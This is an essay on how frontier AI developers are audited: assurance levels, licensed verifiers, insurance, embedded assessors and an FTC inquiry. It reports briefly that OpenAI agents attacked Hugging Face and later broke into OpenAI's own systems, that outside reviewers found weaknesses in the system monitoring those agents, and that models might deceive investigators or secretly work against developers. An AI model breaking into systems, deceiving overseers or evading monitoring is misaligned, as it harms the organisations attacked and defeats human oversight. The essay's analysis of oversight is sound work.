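Even an honest auditor can miss a shortfall if the developer decides where to look. The auditor who sampled 20 training runs was almost certain to find an unmonitored one, but the chance may be zero if the developer picks the 20 runs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for the resulting mistake of drawing a wrong conclusion about the whole company from accurate findings about one part of it. For example, auditors might confirm that a developer controls its best-known product well and never see an internal model with wider permissions and weaker safeguards.

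A developer can also take care only while the auditors are there. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution until it was over. Suppose a year of care costs an AI developer $200 million, and it knows that auditors will come every March. Being careful only for that month costs about $17 million and saves the other $183 million. Surprise visits make this harder, as do tamper-proof records from ordinary weeks. In an older essay, *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Miles Brundage considered the possibility that a laboratory would deceive auditors about which model to examine, and proposed paying whistleblowers who expose such tricks.

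The lack of an agreed standard causes a different problem, because auditors may then fault developers that were careful. If f is the chance of this, care pays only if

a × (d − f) × F ≥ $200 million.

If an audit every other year has a 20% chance of catching a careless developer and a 5% chance of wrongly faulting a careful one, the left side falls from $200 million to $150 million, and carelessness is profitable again. Such errors are likely. Safety researchers in the TASTE study often disagreed about which of two research proposals was better, and auditors could disagree just as much about whether a month of testing was enough.

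For now, auditors can check whether a developer did what its own safety framework promised, but a vague framework gives them little to check.

### Four levels of assurance

The conclusions an audit can support depend on what the auditors see. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, each requiring more access than the one before.

| Level | Length | What auditors must see | What they can find | What they may miss |
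|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, which they test from outside; an overview of its safeguards; written statements from the company | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2: Moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing power, decisions and incidents; staff from several departments | Negligence; test results that the company selected because they looked good | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
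| 3: High | Years | All models and training data; internal messages about safety; anything else they ask for | Most corner-cutting and concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4: Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all computing; hardware; sites and staff at short notice | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

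For hidden effort, the biggest difference is between the first two levels. At level 1, auditors can report that they found no dangerous ability in the model in three weeks, but they mostly take the company's word for what its staff did. At level 2, they repeat some of the company's own tests, compare written policies with records of real decisions, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They could learn, for instance, that staff had skipped a required test and that executives had released the model anyway.

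Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as a minimum for all developers of advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult at best. They considered level 4, which is meant to convince even a rival government, infeasible. They thought both might become possible during 2027 with enough investment.

The paper roughly estimates that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. These costs are small compared with the $200 million a year that carelessness saves in the example. Developers are more likely to object to giving auditors access, which could expose trade secrets or help someone steal a model. The paper suggests borrowing a method from company mergers, in which a separate team reads confidential files in a sealed-off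 digital room. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should assume the worst and say so, as financial auditors already do. Withholding facts would then hurt a company, even facts that it could not easily prove to the public.

Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI developers, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they stand to gain from demand for audits. But they also propose that auditors disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and working for a developer. At level 3, auditors' funding would also have to come from someone other than the company they audit.

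### Licensed private verifiers

Some reformers want governments to license private auditors instead of inspecting AI developers themselves. Governments would set the desired outcomes, and independent verification organisations would compete to certify developers. AI Frontiers traces the idea to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who calls it "regulatory markets", and to the policy writer Dean Ball. The nonprofit Fathom has turned Ball's version into model legislation.

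Supporters of licensed private verifiers argue that officials understand AI less well than developers do, and that any rules officials write will soon be out of date. Private verifiers could hire specialists and revise their tests every few months. The state would have some control because it could withdraw the licence of a verifier that did poor work. In Ball's version, according to *Liability for misuse of models*, certification is optional, and a developer that earns it gains protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models.

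The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers. Connecticut has created a pilot program with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it. A California bill that would have offered developers protection from liability failed in 2026.

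The AI Frontiers essay, which the Institute for Law and AI republished, objects that developers would usually choose and pay their verifiers, as the plants did in Gujarat. Competition would then reward lenient verifiers. In the earlier example, a careless firm with $5 billion expected to pay $100 million a year for disasters. A certificate that shielded it from all such claims would be worth that much each year, so the firm would have every reason to look for the least demanding verifier. The public would lose the threat of a lawsuit and might get very little inspection in return.

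The essay proposes compulsory insurance instead, because an insurer that overlooks carelessness loses its own money. A post from the Institute for Law and AI adds that an insurer may care more about precautions than its customers do. For example, making a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours' houses, and that extra protection benefits a company that insures the whole street but not the homeowner.

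But an insurer still has to check that the precautions exist. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether customers have the controls they claim. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never built a way to verify such claims. Compulsory insurance would therefore do little to remove the need for an auditor, though it would change who hires one.

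The Gujarat experiment suggests a simpler fix. A state could keep private verifiers and their expertise but assign them to developers at random, pay them from a common fund and have someone repeat a sample of their work. Random assignment would be hard at first because so few organisations are qualified, and a verifier might have to assess a developer it already worked with. Central payment and repeat checks would not have that problem.

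### Six days at OpenAI

In practice, AI developers still decide which outsiders come in and what they see. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the results.

The attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to invite two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to study how its agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their access in unusual detail. OpenAI first planned for them to spend two days on its premises at the end of July, then invited them back for two more days in early August and another two in mid-August.

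The extra visits made a large difference. At first the researchers had about 285 records of individual agents' actions, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI ran a broader search and supplied 1,196 records, some of which the researchers already had. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved, but they could ask for more data. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

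The outside researchers had seven questions to answer about what the agents did and why, and OpenAI set the range of dates they were to study. Their scope excluded how OpenAI investigated the attack on Hugging Face, what it planned to fix, and a later break-in by agents to OpenAI's own systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own report, released the same day, covered the events before and after. The outside researchers did not see that report in advance or check its claims. Their work greatly improved public knowledge of the agents, but it was not designed to show whether OpenAI had been careless.

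The three researchers also had far too much material to read, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents made mistakes that the researchers did not catch for some time. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. Wijk and colleagues did not notice the model lying to them, but said they might not have been able to tell if it had.

METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any confidential information from the report. The researchers kept the right to say whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and they said it had not, except in the places they marked.

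METR openly acknowledged that refusing payment did not make it wholly independent, since it needs companies to keep inviting it in. The report says that the researchers worried about discouraging developers from asking for outside help after future incidents, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Gujarat's auditors had a cruder version of the same problem. A legal right of entry would help with this problem in a way that changing who pays the auditor would not.

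METR and Redwood also tested deeper access between 21 July and 11 August. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher, who could examine OpenAI's internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. The researchers had an escort and used company devices that never left the building. They found several weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, the kind of shortfall that outsiders cannot see and an audit should find.

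The public learned less from this exercise than OpenAI did. The company received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, in October. This time they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

### Embedded assessors

Soon after Dario Amodei and Sam Altman promised outside evaluators access like an employee's, a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions the companies should meet (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access*, 2026).

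Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team this kind of access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish its results and that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Anthropic chose its evaluators, which include the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms.

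| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; narrower than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research | Test whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months; restrictions on using what staff tell them |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
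| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

METR can set its own priorities within the one training run it covers and sample the model at different stages. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's tests, which is close to measuring hidden effort. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions.

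But the assessors have much less access than an employee. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If someone not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, though it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

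These rules matter most for facts that only staff know. An engineer who wanted to tell an assessor that a manager had cut a test short would have to do it with the company's knowledge, a few weeks after OpenAI dismissed a researcher who said it was because of how he had communicated with METR. All three dismissed researchers criticised the new terms. Mowshowitz quotes Mikita Balesni as saying that auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access during Balesni's last week at the company.

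OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Its point about standards is fair, and a first attempt at work this sensitive was likely to be cautious. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is more critical, because OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors may investigate and gave each of them different terms. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

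None of the four assessors has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mowshowitz identified this gap, which is the most important one for hidden effort. The assessors will study models, monitoring and tests. Parts of their work reach level 2 on the scale that Brundage and colleagues proposed, since they will have access to training data, internal records and some staff. But level 2 also covers how the company makes decisions, and Transluce may not get information on how test results affect releases until a second assessment, which it and OpenAI intend to hold in early 2027.

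The arrangement also includes no penalty. If Apollo finds a serious shortfall in the spring, OpenAI will suffer bad publicity, and OpenAI can choose not to renew. Publishing the terms at least lets outsiders see how limited the access is, which they could not do for most earlier assessments.

### An investigator that needs no invitation

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can question a developer without its permission. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reported that the FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for information. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, which cites a source who spoke to Axios, the commission wants documents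 about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and what the companies say about privacy. It also plans to question their top executives.

The FTC can ask for the internal messages that OpenAI's assessors cannot read, and OpenAI cannot end the inquiry by declining to renew a contract.

The commission's legal powers are less suited to the problem. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, explains that the commission can investigate unfair or deceptive practices that affect consumers. A careless developer that promised little might not have deceived anyone. The commission also opened its investigation after the incidents, and it has not said whether it has found any violations or what it would do about them. Judging whether a test was thorough would require specialists like those at METR, who could do more with the commission's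 power to demand records than with the access a developer gives visitors.
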